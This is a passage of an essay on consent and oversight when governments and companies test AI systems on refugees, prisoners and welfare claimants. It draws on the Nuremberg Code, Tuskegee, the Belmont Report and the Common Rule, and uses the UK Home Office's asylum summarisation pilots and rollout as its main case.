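# Testing AI systems on people who cannot refuse: consent, experiment and oversight in live deployment

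## Why research on people needs their consent

A patient who joins a drug trial signs a form that explains the drug and its risks, and may leave the trial at any time. In 2024 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, piloted a language model without telling the asylum seekers whose interviews it processed. The model summarized interview transcripts for the officials who decide claims, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). In April 2026 a minister, Alex Norris, confirmed that the department releases no details of its process or tools to claimants, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026).

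Research ethics, the principles and rules on when scientists may experiment on people, protects patients. Governments, aid agencies and companies also test AI systems on live cases, and many of the people in those cases are refugees, prisoners or welfare claimants, who cannot refuse without losing food, liberty, income or protection. It is harder to say whether research ethics should protect them too. To answer that, we first need to understand why researchers need consent, and the rules on consent grew out of particular abuses.

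### Nuremberg and Tuskegee

After the Second World War, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried German doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Its 1947 judgment set out ten conditions for a permissible experiment, now known as *The Nuremberg Code*. Under the first, voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". The person must have the legal capacity to consent, must be "so situated as to be able to exercise free power of choice", without force, deceit or duress, and must understand enough about the experiment to decide. Whoever runs the experiment is personally responsible for the quality of the consent and cannot delegate that duty. Because "so situated" refers to a person's circumstances, a prisoner who understands and signs a consent form may still not have consented.

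The Nuremberg Code's other nine conditions apply even when the subject consents. An experiment must promise useful results that no other method could give, build on earlier knowledge, avoid unnecessary suffering and carry no more risk than the importance of the problem warrants. Scientists must stop if they have probable cause to expect injury, disability or death. Subjects may also end the experiment, but only if they reach a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible. Patients today have a much broader right to withdraw.

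No office enforced the Code, and a gross violation was already under way in the United States. In 1932 the US Public Health Service, working with the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama, had begun to record the natural course of syphilis in Black men. The study began with 600 men, 399 of whom had the disease, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*. The researchers did not obtain informed consent. They told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", a local name for several ailments, and gave them free examinations, meals and burial insurance. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice for syphilis, but the researchers did not offer it. The study continued until 1972, twenty-five years after the Code was written, when a press report led to an official review. The reviewers found the results "disproportionately meager"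 compared with the known risks.

The men in the Tuskegee study could in principle have stopped turning up. But the researchers hid from them that the study withheld treatment for syphilis, so when the men accepted a doctor's care, they did not consent to the research.

The Tuskegee case also shows a reason for requiring consent that applies more to research than to ordinary treatment. A doctor is trying to make the patient better, and the patient can rely on that shared aim up to a point. A researcher is trying to find something out, and the knowledge mostly benefits other people, later. So the researcher can have a reason to keep someone in a study even when leaving would be better for that person. At Tuskegee, curing the men would have spoiled the data. Asking for consent lets the person who would bear a risk for others decide whether to take it.

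### The three principles of the Belmont Report

Two years after the Tuskegee study ended, Congress set up a national commission to identify the principles behind rules of this kind. The commission's *Belmont Report* (1979), which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still publishes as the basis of its policy, sets out three principles and ties each to a practical requirement.

Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those whose ability to do so is reduced by illness, disability or severe restrictions on their liberty. It requires informed consent, which the commissioners divided into information, comprehension and voluntariness. They suggested that researchers disclose what a "reasonable volunteer" would want to know, which may be more than a patient would, because the volunteer is taking a risk that their own care does not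 require. They made the researcher responsible for comprehension, which means fitting the explanation to the person's language and capacities and checking that the person has understood it. Voluntariness rules out coercion, meaning a threat of harm made to obtain compliance, and undue influence, which usually works through an excessive or improper reward. The commissioners also counted threatening to withdraw health services to which someone is entitled as undue influence. They warned that an acceptable inducement can become an undue one when the person is especially vulnerable. A free meal, for example, matters much more to someone who is short of food than to a professor.

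Beneficence is the duty not to harm people and to make the balance of benefit over harm as good as possible. It requires a systematic assessment of risks and benefits, which starts with whether the study's assumptions are valid and then considers how likely and how serious the harms are. The assessment also covers whether the study needs human subjects at all. It must include physical, legal, social and economic harms, and the last three are the most likely to matter for software that helps decide claims.

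Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits, so it requires fair selection of subjects. The commissioners wanted reviewers to ask whether researchers had picked welfare patients, ethnic minorities or people in institutions because they were easy to reach or manipulate. They cited Tuskegee, where poor rural Black men bore the whole burden of studying a disease that was not confined to them. When research carries risk and offers its subjects no treatment, researchers should turn to less burdened groups first, unless the research is directly about the burdened group's own condition. That exception is wide enough to cover testing how well a tool summarises asylum interviews, which can't be done without asylum interviews, so the testers can't simply switch to better-off people.

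From the start, it was unclear whether the rules on research consent covered software for public administration. In a footnote, the Belmont Report declined to set policy on social experimentation because its problems might differ substantially from those of medical and behavioural research, and left the subject to a successor body.

### Helsinki, the Common Rule and whom they bind

The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, adopted its declaration on medical research in 1964 and has revised it many times, most recently as the *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024). The latest revision added protection for vulnerable populations and stronger commitments to fairness, according to the Pan American Health Organization's notice *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024). Practical Neurology's *Updated World Medical Association Declaration of Helsinki for Medical Research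 Ethics Released* (2024) also lists consent as an ongoing process, where older practice often stopped at one signature, and the responsible inclusion of groups that research has neglected. The emphasis on inclusion is in tension with simple protection, because a group kept out of every study for its own safety ends up with treatments that nobody has checked on people like them. The same would hold for software. The declaration states principles for medical research, but it has no legal force of its own.

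American researchers must follow the Common Rule, named for the many federal departments that share it and published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Protection of Human Subjects*. Unless a study is exempt, an independent committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve it before it starts. The board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. It can require changes, reject a study, or suspend one that causes unexpected serious harm. To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimized the risks, that the risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, that the selection of subjects is fair and that the researchers will seek consent. Subjects vulnerable to coercion or undue influence need extra safeguards, and the rule expressly includes economically disadvantaged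 people in this group. The consent form must tell people that they will not lose any benefits to which they are otherwise entitled if they refuse or leave later.

That last sentence would help a welfare claimant a great deal if it applied. But the rule has exceptions, including one for federal studies of public benefit programmes. Under the rule, a board that does review a trial should not weigh the possible long-range effects of applying the results, such as effects on public policy. Those effects could be most of what is at stake when officials may later use the tool on everybody.

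The larger gap is in whom the rule covers. It applies to research that a participating federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, and it defines research as systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A company that tests a product on its own users with its own money will mostly fall outside the rule, since no department pays for the work. An agency that tries out a new tool can say that it wants to improve its service, not to produce general knowledge. HHS reasons similarly about hospitals. Under its *Quality Improvement Activities FAQs*, most efforts to improve the quality of care are not research that the regulations cover, though some also have a research purpose. An older HHS version of that guidance lists four questions in order, any of which can take a project outside the regulations: whether the activity is research,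 whether it involves human subjects, whether it is exempt and, if not, whether HHS conducts or supports it or the institution has promised to follow the rules anyway.

Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, operational work in support of homeland security, defence or intelligence is not research, whatever its design, and each agency decides what counts as operational work of this kind. A US border agency that tries out a screening model would therefore have a large say in whether research ethics applies to the trial. The rule does not apply to the British Home Office.

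The protections are strongest in medicine and in publicly funded or university research. They are weaker where a company or agency is changing its own service, and this is how most people will encounter an AI system that is being tested.

### Randomised trials, A/B tests and pilots

Suppose an employment office wants to know whether a model that suggests vacancies helps people to find work. The office could let caseworkers choose which clients get the suggestions, then compare those clients' results with everyone else's. But caseworkers might pick younger or better educated clients, who would have found work sooner anyway. MacKay (2023), in *The Ethics of Public Policy Experiments*, calls this selection bias, meaning that the people who get an intervention differ systematically from those who do not, in ways that may also affect the outcome.

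A randomised trial deals with the problem by choosing at random who gets the model. The office takes 1,000 jobseekers and gives 500 the model and 500 the usual service. The two groups will then be alike on average in age, schooling and everything else, including things nobody thought to record. After six months, 150 people in the model group have jobs (30%) and 125 in the other (25%). The five-point gap is due either to the model or to luck, and in groups of this size luck alone often produces a gap of two or three points, so five is only suggestive. With 2,000 people in each group, the same gap would be very hard to put down to luck. Larger trials are more reliable, but they also put more people through something untested.

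Governments have tested policies by random assignment for decades. MacKay describes an experiment that the US government began in Seattle and Denver in 1970. It randomly assigned almost 5,000 low- and middle-income households to a guaranteed income, job counselling and training, both, or the existing arrangements, for three or five years.

Statistically, an A/B test of an online product is a randomised trial. A shop shows one version of its checkout page to 50,000 visitors and another to a further 50,000. If 2,000 of the first group buy something and 2,150 of the second do, the shop keeps the second version. By custom, the visitors usually do not know about the test and no committee reviews it, but the stakes for each of them are close to nil. The custom is harder to defend when the same method decides which of two versions of a model handles someone's benefit claim.

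A pilot is a limited live deployment that should inform a decision about wider use. Live deployment means using a tool on real people whose treatment it can affect. A pilot can be a randomised trial, but often it has no comparison group, or has one shaped by convenience. The Home Office, for example, chose the units for its asylum pilot by their availability. A pilot of this kind can show that a tool runs and that staff will tolerate it, but it is weaker evidence that the tool caused the results that followed.

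### Why laboratory tests are not enough

Laboratory testing can remove many faults from an AI system before it affects anyone, and an organisation that skips it has no excuse. But it cannot fully show how the system will perform in live use, partly because the mix of cases may be different. Say a model for spotting benefit fraud catches 90% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Its developers test it on 1,000 old claims, half of them fraudulent. It flags 450 fraudulent claims and 25 honest ones, so about one flag in nineteen is wrong. In the live service, only 20 claims in 1,000 are fraudulent. The model now flags 18 fraudulent claims and 49 honest ones, so nearly three flags in four are wrong. Its error rates have not changed, but because fraud is rarer in the live service, it wrongly flags more honest claimants.

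Live data also differ from test data, since real interviews go off topic, interpreters make mistakes and files arrive incomplete. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025) found that studies of language models as sources of health information mostly use controlled material, such as licensing exam questions and structured case descriptions, and that rigorous tests on everyday questions are missing. The paper does not establish how much performance falls in live use.

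The British asylum tool gives a rough hint of that. During the pilot, specialists checked every summary and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) reports that after the rollout to all caseworkers in April 2026, 45 of the 203 summaries that the department checked failed, about 22%. The two checks may have marked summaries differently, so the figures do not prove that the tool got worse. The share of summaries checked certainly fell. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the campaign group Open Rights Group, says the department's experts checked 0.3% between April and July.

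An organisation can learn some of this without affecting anyone by running a model silently on live cases while officials decide as before. This tests the model on real data from the real population, but it doesn't test how officials respond to the output. The organisation can find out whether tired caseworkers stop reading the transcript once they have a summary, or approve whatever the model suggests at the end of the day, only by having them use the output to decide real claims.

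The Belmont commissioners saw the same problem in medicine. They wrote that avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, and that the learning may itself expose people to harm. They did not think that leaving new procedures untested was the safe alternative, and they wanted radically new ones to be formally studied early on. MacKay notes that one good trial does not settle the matter everywhere, citing the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who caution against applying results from one setting directly to another. A model that works in Zurich may need another trial in Athens. If an AI system is going to help decide what happens to refugees or claimants, some of them will be among the first people it is used on, whether or not anyone calls that a test. The open questions are how to run the test and on whom.

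## When a deployment counts as an experiment

In most institutions, who checks a project depends on whether it counts as an experiment. Research on people goes to an ethics committee, while a change to how a service runs goes to a manager. In *Prototype Ethics*, a doctoral thesis on testing technology outside the laboratory, Mollen (2025) separates the institutional question of whether some authority's rules cover a project from the moral question of whether the people who run it owe its subjects what researchers owe theirs. The US Common Rule does not cover the UK Home Office, but the Home Office could still have those moral duties.

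The moral claim needs a definition of an experiment, and four are in use. A deployment might count as an experiment because it aims at general knowledge, because it deliberately treats groups differently, because someone means to learn from it, or because nobody yet knows much about the technology. The British asylum tools are a good test case. The same software went through a small, careful pilot and then a national rollout with far fewer checks, and which of the two was the experiment depends on the definition.

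### The asylum pilots

The Home Office has two tools, and according to Open Rights Group both use OpenAI's GPT-4o. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a chat-style search that finds and summarises official notes on conditions in claimants' home countries.

The department tried out the summarisation tool in two eight-week phases, in May and June 2024 and in September and October. Sixty decision-makers used it in the first phase and 45 in the second, while a comparison group of 15 worked without it each time. The users logged 334 cases and the comparison group 95. By the staff's own records, users spent an average of 23 minutes less on each transcript, a saving of 32%.

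When specialists withdrew a summary (the 9% mentioned earlier), the case went ahead in the ordinary way. This was considerate towards the claimants, but it meant the department measured the effect of the tool together with a specialist who removed its worst output. The pilot therefore did not test what a decision-maker does with a summary that leaves out the central fact of a claim.

Reviewers also checked a sample of decisions from both groups and upheld similar proportions. The Home Office concluded from this that the tool did not affect decision quality, but the pilot was too small to support that conclusion. If officials grant about half of all claims, chance alone will often produce a gap of five or six percentage points in the grant rate between groups of 334 and 95 cases. The gap has to exceed about eleven points before anyone can confidently attribute it to the tool. For a nationality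 that makes up a tenth of the cases, the comparison is between about 33 cases and nine or ten, and the gap would have to exceed 35 points. The Home Office found no significant difference for the most common nationality and said that the pilot was too small to test the rest.

The policy search pilot ran from October to December 2024 in two other units. It compared 50 users with 30 non-users, across 270 and 214 logged cases respectively. Users reported saving 37 minutes a case, though only 54% of those who answered a survey wanted to keep the tool.

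The evaluators advised the department to fix the tools' known limitations before a full rollout, monitor accuracy and use continuously in the early stages, check whether the effects differed between kinds of case, and carry out a full evaluation afterwards. One limitation was that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from, because the designers had left the references out to keep the pilot technically simple.

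### The national rollout

All asylum decision-makers had the policy search tool by July 2025. The summarisation tool became operational on 27 April 2026, and the minister, Alex Norris, told Parliament in an answer published the next day that arrangements for evaluating it and collecting feedback were "being set out", according to Parallel Parliament.

| | Pilot, 2024 | Rollout, April to July 2026 |
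|---|---|---|
| Users | 60, then 45, in two units | All asylum caseworkers |
| Cases | 334 logged | Roughly 70,000 (outside estimate) |
| Summaries that specialists checked | All | 203, or about 0.3% |
| People working without the tool | 15 in each phase | None |
| Published evaluation | Yes | No |
| Claimants told | No | No |

The 0.3% is an estimate because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool has produced. Illingworth estimated that number by multiplying an average of 17,515 cases a month by four. If the real number of summaries were a tenth of that, specialists would still have checked no more than 3% of them.

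The 203 checks produced the 45 failures already mentioned and 139 passes, leaving 19 summaries without a published result. Summaries that failed or raised a query went to a second review. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, a news report on the campaign group's full findings, says that reviewers failed 30 of the 56 summaries they looked at.

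The first-round failure rate of 22% is not comparable with the pilot's 9%, because the marking changed in between. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. The department described the later marking form in a freedom of information response that Illingworth quotes. Under that form, a summary fails if it does not help the reader get their bearings in the case or if it scores badly on factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot fail it. The later check is therefore more lenient about omissions and possibly stricter about usefulness. If the 203 are a fair sample, something like a fifth of the summaries in live use fall short of the department's own standard, and specialists checked hardly any of those before they reached the decision-maker.

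Expert testing of the policy search tool has also stopped. In April 2026 Norris said that it was continuing, but in August Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed that it had ended, the Electronic Immigration Network reports. The independent chief inspector of borders and immigration had meanwhile inspected asylum casework in general. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) gave AI one paragraph, and judged that the search tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied".

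The Home Office has replied to its critics that caseworkers make the decisions. Norris told Parliament that they cannot use the summarisation tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence first, and that routine quality checks cover whether they considered every document. This answers the fear that a language model is refusing refugees, but it is a weaker answer to the worry that the summary steers the caseworker. Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes saved were minutes spent on the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That doesn't quite follow, because someone returning to a case after some weeks may well read a long transcript faster with an outline, and some pilot users described the summary as a refresher. But the evaluators relied on users' own accounts of whether the summary had influenced them. None of those interviewed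 thought it had, and people are poor judges of such things.

Alsherif and Deen (2026) add, in a briefing for parliamentarians called *AI in Asylum Decisions*, that the department does not require caseworkers to check the output against its source. One of them is a campaigner at Open Rights Group and the other is at SOAS University of London. Caseworkers are also under strain. By Tuckett's calculation, 54% of decisions met the quality standard in the year to October 2025, against a target of 75%, and 84% of the decision-makers who answered the inspectors' survey said that senior managers put quantity first. Caseworkers under that pressure seem more likely to rely on a summary. But where so many unaided decisions fall short, a good summary might improve them.

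We can't tell which from the rollout. Open Rights Group calculated that the average monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the time from interview to decision had grown by 29%. The tool may have played no part in either change. Staff numbers, the mix of cases and policy all change from one year to the next, and since every caseworker got the tool at once, there is no group without it to compare.

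Claimants could catch some of the errors themselves, since they know what they said. They can correct the record of their interview, but they don't see the summary, and Turley confirmed in August that the department still did not tell them about the AI. *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), written by barristers for Open Rights Group, concludes that parts of this practice are likely to be unlawful, particularly where applicants do not know about the tools. It cites procedural fairness, data protection and equality law, as the Electronic Immigration Network reported. A campaign group commissioned the opinion, and a court may disagree. Open Rights Group wants the department to suspend both tools, pay for an independent audit and ask the chief inspector to inspect them. No independent inspection has taken place so far.

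### Aiming at general knowledge

The summarisation pilot comes close to meeting the Common Rule's definition of research, which requires that a study be designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. It had a comparison group, a case log, a survey and interviews, and the Home Office published the results as research. If an American university had run the same study with federal money, it would probably have had to ask a review board first. The rollout is nowhere near the definition because it is ordinary casework with new software.

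A committee would therefore spend its time on 334 cases in which a specialist had already read the summary, and none on the tens of thousands in which specialists had read almost no summaries. A department that wanted to avoid the committee could drop the comparison group and the survey, which are the parts of the pilot that help later claimants. Mollen discusses this as regulatory arbitrage, in which organisations have a reason to move their testing to where the ethical duties are lighter.

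Starting early can also become a reason for lighter rules later. In February 2025 the British government published its AI Playbook, which guides departments on using AI safely. Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the Playbook's principles for these tools and referred to the pilots in its explanation, although both national rollouts came after the Playbook was published. Neither tool is on the government's public register of algorithms. According to Illingworth, the department's explanation is that development began before registration became mandatory.

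The narrow definition has a good argument behind it. Research needs special rules because a researcher's interests can conflict with the subject's, as they did at Tuskegee. A service exists for the people who use it and already answers to courts, inspectors and Parliament, so a second layer of review may only add delay. Hospitals could not function if every change to a ward routine needed a committee's approval.

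That argument fits asylum casework badly. Unlike a doctor treating a patient, the Home Office is trying to clear a backlog with a tool meant to save its officials' time, so a claimant has no grounds to assume that it shares their interests. The ordinary controls also depend on people knowing that something has gone wrong. Claimants can appeal against a refusal, but they can hardly complain about an omission in a document they were never told about.

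Mollen rejects four possible reasons for holding scientists to stricter rules than companies and public bodies: that scientific research can do more harm, that it happens in a different setting, that it has a different goal, and that researchers have a different role. A 2012 Facebook study described in the thesis shows how odd the present distinction can be. Facebook changed the number of cheerful and gloomy posts in users' feeds to see whether the users' own posts changed in response. Researchers from Cornell University worked on the study and asked their review board about it. The board decided that it had nothing to review because Facebook had collected the data on its own, though this made no difference to the users' position.

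### Treating groups differently on purpose

A second definition, based on design rather than motive, says that an organisation is experimenting if it deliberately gives some people one thing and other people another in order to compare them. An outsider can check this without guessing what the managers had in mind, by finding out whether the 15 decision-makers without the tool existed.

This definition excludes too many serious cases. The Tuskegee researchers assigned no one to a treatment. Uber began testing self-driving cars on American public roads in 2015, and Mollen writes that in Arizona it did so without informing the public. It suspended the tests there after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Uber had no comparison group of streets, but it was still experimenting on the people who crossed the streets where it tested.

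For the asylum tools, the definition gives the same result as the Common Rule. The pilots count as experiments and the rollouts don't, because the rollouts treated everyone the same way. It is hard to see why a claimant should have a stronger complaint about a tool when half the officials use it than when all of them do. Using a comparison group may raise a question of fairness between the two groups, but it is also the best way to find out whether a tool does harm.

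### Meaning to learn

In Mollen's own account, "real-world research" need not aim at general knowledge. It requires only that the people in charge explicitly intend to learn something about an intervention, and that they do so under real conditions, where they control much less than in a laboratory. A company that wants to know only whether its own product works would count, and so would a city trying out cameras on one street. The European Union's AI Act similarly defines testing in real-world conditions partly by the aim of gathering data.

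Both asylum pilots count as experiments, and there is a case for counting the rollout of the summarisation tool too. The department checks some summaries and runs a complaints inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Illingworth reports that the department explains the lack of an independent audit by saying the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". If the department is still iterating on the tools, it is learning from the people it uses them on.

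But this case gets weaker as the department does less. If it closed the inbox and stopped the checks, it would learn nothing and so, on this definition, would no longer be experimenting, although the claimants would be worse off. Also, the organisation itself declares its intention, and few outsiders will be able to contradict it.

The definition may also be too broad. In a chapter written with the philosopher Michael Klenk, Mollen concedes that if "experiment" covers everything people do in order to learn something, the word is too vague to be useful. It would include a caseworker trying a new opening question to see how well it works. Mollen and Klenk instead find the moral similarity between these cases in what they call coupling, meaning that people can't use the street, website or service without also becoming test subjects.

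### New technology as an experiment on society

The fourth definition does not depend on intention. In 1983 Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, writing on engineering ethics, described engineering as a social experiment. In 1994 the sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer described society as a laboratory. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, has since made the idea more exact by calling a technology experimental when there is little operational experience with it, so that its social benefits and risks are uncertain or unknown.

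Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a philosophy blog, explains the definition by comparing a new bridge with the launch of the iPhone. Engineers have built many bridges and understand the principles well, so regulators can assess a new one for risk by listing what might go wrong and roughly estimating the probabilities. With the iPhone they faced uncertainty, because nobody could have listed all the possible outcomes. Experimental technologies also present what van de Poel calls a control dilemma. While a technology is new, society could still change it easily but does not know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, too much depends on the technology to change it easily.

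Under van de Poel's definition, the asylum rollout is an experiment, and a bigger one than the pilot. GPT-4o was already well known, but people's experience of drafting emails with it is little evidence of whether it notices which sentence in a three-hour interview matters to a claim for protection. The definition also covers unplanned uses. Tuckett's inspectors found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters, though the department permits neither for that purpose. Managers told the inspectors that they had dealt with these cases. Nobody had designed a study or set out to learn anything, but the claimants were still subjected to an untested use of AI.

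Mollen's thesis collects several criticisms of the idea. The philosopher Martin Peterson argues that it is essentially irrelevant whether a new technology is a social experiment, because we can ask how likely it is to hurt people, what good it does and whether they agreed to it without using the word. Peter Kroes objects that bringing a technology into society differs from an experiment in the natural or social sciences. Scientists usually control the conditions well enough to stop an experiment, but when a country takes up a new technology, nobody is outside the system and able to stop it. Sven Ove Hansson complains that some writers now use "experiment" for activities whose most striking feature is that nobody planned or monitored them, which is nearly the opposite of what the word used to mean. Other scholars charge more generally that the word has become too elastic to distinguish anything.

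Hansson's complaint is partly justified in the asylum case. The problem with the rollout seems to be how little it resembles an experiment. It has no comparison group, no published measure of success and no stated point at which the department would stop, so calling it an experiment might make it sound more rigorous than it is.

Van de Poel can be defended as offering a way to judge rollouts more than a description of them. We imagine that introducing a technology is an experiment and ask whether it would be an acceptable one. On this reading, a deployment without monitoring can still be called an experiment, and the lack of monitoring is a fault in it. Van de Poel also wants societies to move from tacit to explicit experiments, which means admitting that a rollout will teach us things and arranging to learn them while there is still time to change it. This answers Hansson fairly well and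 Kroes in part, because if nobody can stop a rollout, that is worth knowing before launch.

It is less effective against Peterson. Someone who thinks the word "experiment" is irrelevant can accept the duties to watch, learn and stop, and say that they follow from our ignorance of the effects. That seems right. Whatever anybody calls the rollout, the Home Office ought to treat it as provisional as long as it lacks good evidence that its summaries are accurate for every nationality and that decision-makers use them sensibly.

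### Going by what the operator knows

The rival definitions try to settle both what counts as an experiment and who gets protection, and it makes sense to separate these questions. "Experiment" can keep roughly its everyday meaning of an intervention on people carried out at least partly to learn what it does. The asylum pilots were experiments in this sense, and the rollout is at most a weak example. But the word should not decide who gets protection. A better test is whether the operator lacks good evidence of what the system does to the people in this setting, and whether an error could seriously harm them.

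Van de Poel's criterion is the closest of the four to this, but it should require evidence about the present version in its present use rather than operational experience. Experience can accumulate without anyone learning from it. If a fraud model has run for eight years without a proper count of its false accusations, its operator still doesn't know what it does. A department that replaces GPT-4o with a newer model has to gather some of the evidence again.

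This gives sensible results in ordinary cases. The shop with two checkout pages needs no outside review because little is at stake. A bridge of a familiar type doesn't need this kind of review either, because its builders know how it will behave. Running a model silently on live cases does nothing to the claimants beyond using their data. The asylum pilot and the rollout both qualify, and the rollout needs more oversight because it affects far more people with far fewer checks.

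The Common Rule's definition also discourages careful study, because an organisation can avoid review by switching its tool on without studying it. If a deployment instead counted as an experiment whenever evidence about the tool was missing, organisations would have a reason to run a careful pilot, because supplying that evidence would shorten the period of oversight.

This evidence need not have been hard to collect. The Home Office could have drawn lots among the 15 units that, by Tuckett's count, decide initial asylum claims, and given the summarisation tool to about half of them for the first two months. If the outside estimate of 17,500 cases a month is right, each group would have had about 17,500 cases, enough to detect a difference in grant rates of roughly one percentage point. For a nationality with a tenth of the cases, the detectable difference would have been three or four points,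 whereas the pilot could not have detected one smaller than 35 points. The true margins would be somewhat wider, because cases from the same unit tend to be similar. The department would have lost two months of time savings in about half its units.

The first difficulty with this way of drawing the line is who judges the evidence. The Home Office concluded from a pilot with 95 comparison cases that its tool had no effect on decision quality. Leaving that judgment to the operator would bring back the weakness of the definition by intention, which lets an organisation avoid the label of experiment by how it describes its own aims. Somebody outside the department has to be able to say that the evidence isn't good enough.

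The other is the standard's breadth. Governments often do uncertain things to people who depend on them, mostly without software. In 2023 the Home Office introduced a two-hour limit for the main asylum interview, which it later relaxed somewhat. About four in five decision-makers told Tuckett's inspectors that two hours was too short. At the time of a 2021 inspection, when there was no limit, 2.1% of interviews needed a further interview. Between October 2024 and June 2025, 17.7% did. Hasty recruitment and thin training probably account for part of the rise, but no one can say how much because the limit applied across all the units. By the standard proposed here, the interview limit needed watching as much as the AI did. Some officials will see that as a reason to reject the standard, since it would slow down much of government, but it could equally be a reason to have tried the limit in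 half the units first.

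## What it means to be unable to refuse

Asylum seekers in Britain cannot refuse the Home Office's summarisation tool, partly because they are not told about it. A claimant who found out and objected would still have to go through the interview, because there is no other ordinary route to a decision. A clear letter to every claimant would end the secrecy, but claimants still could not refuse the tool.

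People often say that refugees, prisoners and welfare claimants "have no choice" about the systems officials use on them. The phrase covers at least five different conditions, and a remedy for one may not change the others.

### Five ways of having no choice

Captivity is the most obvious reason a person cannot refuse. A prisoner cannot walk out of range of a camera, whatever anyone says about consent. Legal compulsion does not require confinement. Claimants are free to leave the building, but the law makes them lose something if they do. For example, an asylum seeker who misses the interview without a good reason risks having the Home Office treat the claim as withdrawn.

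People depend on a single provider when only one organisation supplies something they need, even if they are not locked up or under a legal order. An aid agency that requires an iris scan before handing out food has this hold over people in a refugee camp. So do the companies that supply tablets to American prisons. *Incarcerated People Lose Treasured Media When Prisons Change Tablet Contracts* (Quandt, 2026) reports that when a prison changes supplier, inmates lose music and games they have paid for, and emails and photographs from their families. The prison chooses the supplier, and nobody compensates the inmates.

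People can fear reprisal even when they have a real right to refuse. A caseworker may tell a claimant that a new tool is entirely optional, but the same caseworker will decide next month whether to cut the claimant's benefit. Even if the caseworker would never hold a refusal against anyone, the claimant's belief that it could happen is enough to make them agree. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki addresses this by requiring someone independent of the relationship to ask for consent when a patient depends on the doctor or may agree under duress.

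Unlike the other conditions, not knowing about a test affects even people with money, lawyers and plenty of alternatives. It is also the easiest condition for an operator to end, by telling people.

Notice helps only people who cannot refuse because they do not know about the test. Where people depend on a service, the operator would have to keep the old service open alongside the new one, on equal terms. A government can exempt people who object from a legal requirement to take part for the length of the test. Captivity is the hardest condition to remedy, so prisoners have their own research rules.

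### Threats, offers and unfair bargains

A person with no choice has not necessarily been wronged. In *Coercion* (1987) and *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer distinguished several ideas that everyday speech blurs. In a hypothetical case that illustrates the differences, Dana claims unemployment benefit and is two months behind with the rent. The employment office is trying out software that interviews claimants by phone and scores how ready they are for work.

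Suppose the caseworker tells Dana that her benefit will stop unless she takes the software's interview, although the law entitles her to the benefit either way. This is coercion, which on Wertheimer's account means threatening to leave someone worse off than they have a right to be, when they have no reasonable alternative to giving in.

Suppose instead that the company behind the software offers Dana £3,000 to let an app record every conversation in her home for a year. She would be no worse off for declining, but she is thinking of the rent and does not take in the page about who will hear the recordings. This is undue inducement, an offer that distorts the person's judgement of the risks. A large payment is not wrong in itself. If someone with no debts could sensibly accept the risk, the payment benefits Dana. If nobody sensible would accept it, reviewers should stop the study, because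 a smaller payment would not reduce the risk.

In a third version, the company offers Dana £5 for the recording of her interview, which will help it build a product to sell to forty employment offices. She understands this and accepts because the money will buy her dinner. The deal leaves her better off, but the company has still exploited her if it pays so little only because she is poor. Wertheimer stressed that exploitation can be consensual and good for both sides. This makes it awkward to forbid, because a ban would protect Dana from an unfair bargain but also leave her without the £5.

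Finally, suppose the only free bookkeeping course in Dana's town uses an AI tutor. The tutor is well tested and the terms are fair. Dana would prefer a human teacher but enrols because she has no alternative. Even so, nobody has wronged her by offering the course.

The philosopher Kenneth Kipnis argues in *Vulnerability in Research Subjects* that a person with no acceptable alternative can still give real consent. A victim who hands a wallet to a gunman saying "your money or your life" has not really consented, so the gunman does not come to own it. A patient with a fatal infection has as little choice about treatment, but does consent and owes the doctor's fee. If the fee were exorbitant, the patient could complain of exploitation. Kipnis therefore advises reviewers to spend less time on "voluntariness" and more on whether the deal is fair.

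The advice works best when whoever makes the offer did not create the shortage. The doctor did not cause the infection, but a prison that offers its inmates a monitored phone has also decided that they will have no other phone. Kipnis partly allows for this, saying that the worry is greater when the person handing out scarce goods also has legal authority over the people who need them.

When an authority controls the alternatives, whether its proposal is an offer or a threat can depend on what we compare it with. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip a beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with the slave's usual day, but a threat compared with what the slave is owed. Governments can raise the same difficulty by changing the law. If Parliament made the software's interview a condition of benefit, Dana's caseworker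 would only be describing the rules, and the requirement would be coercive only if Dana had a moral claim to the benefit without the interview. Wertheimer accepted that coercion depends on such a moral baseline. Calling a deployment coercive therefore cannot settle whether it is wrong, because we first have to decide what people are owed.

### Vulnerability: labels, types and layers

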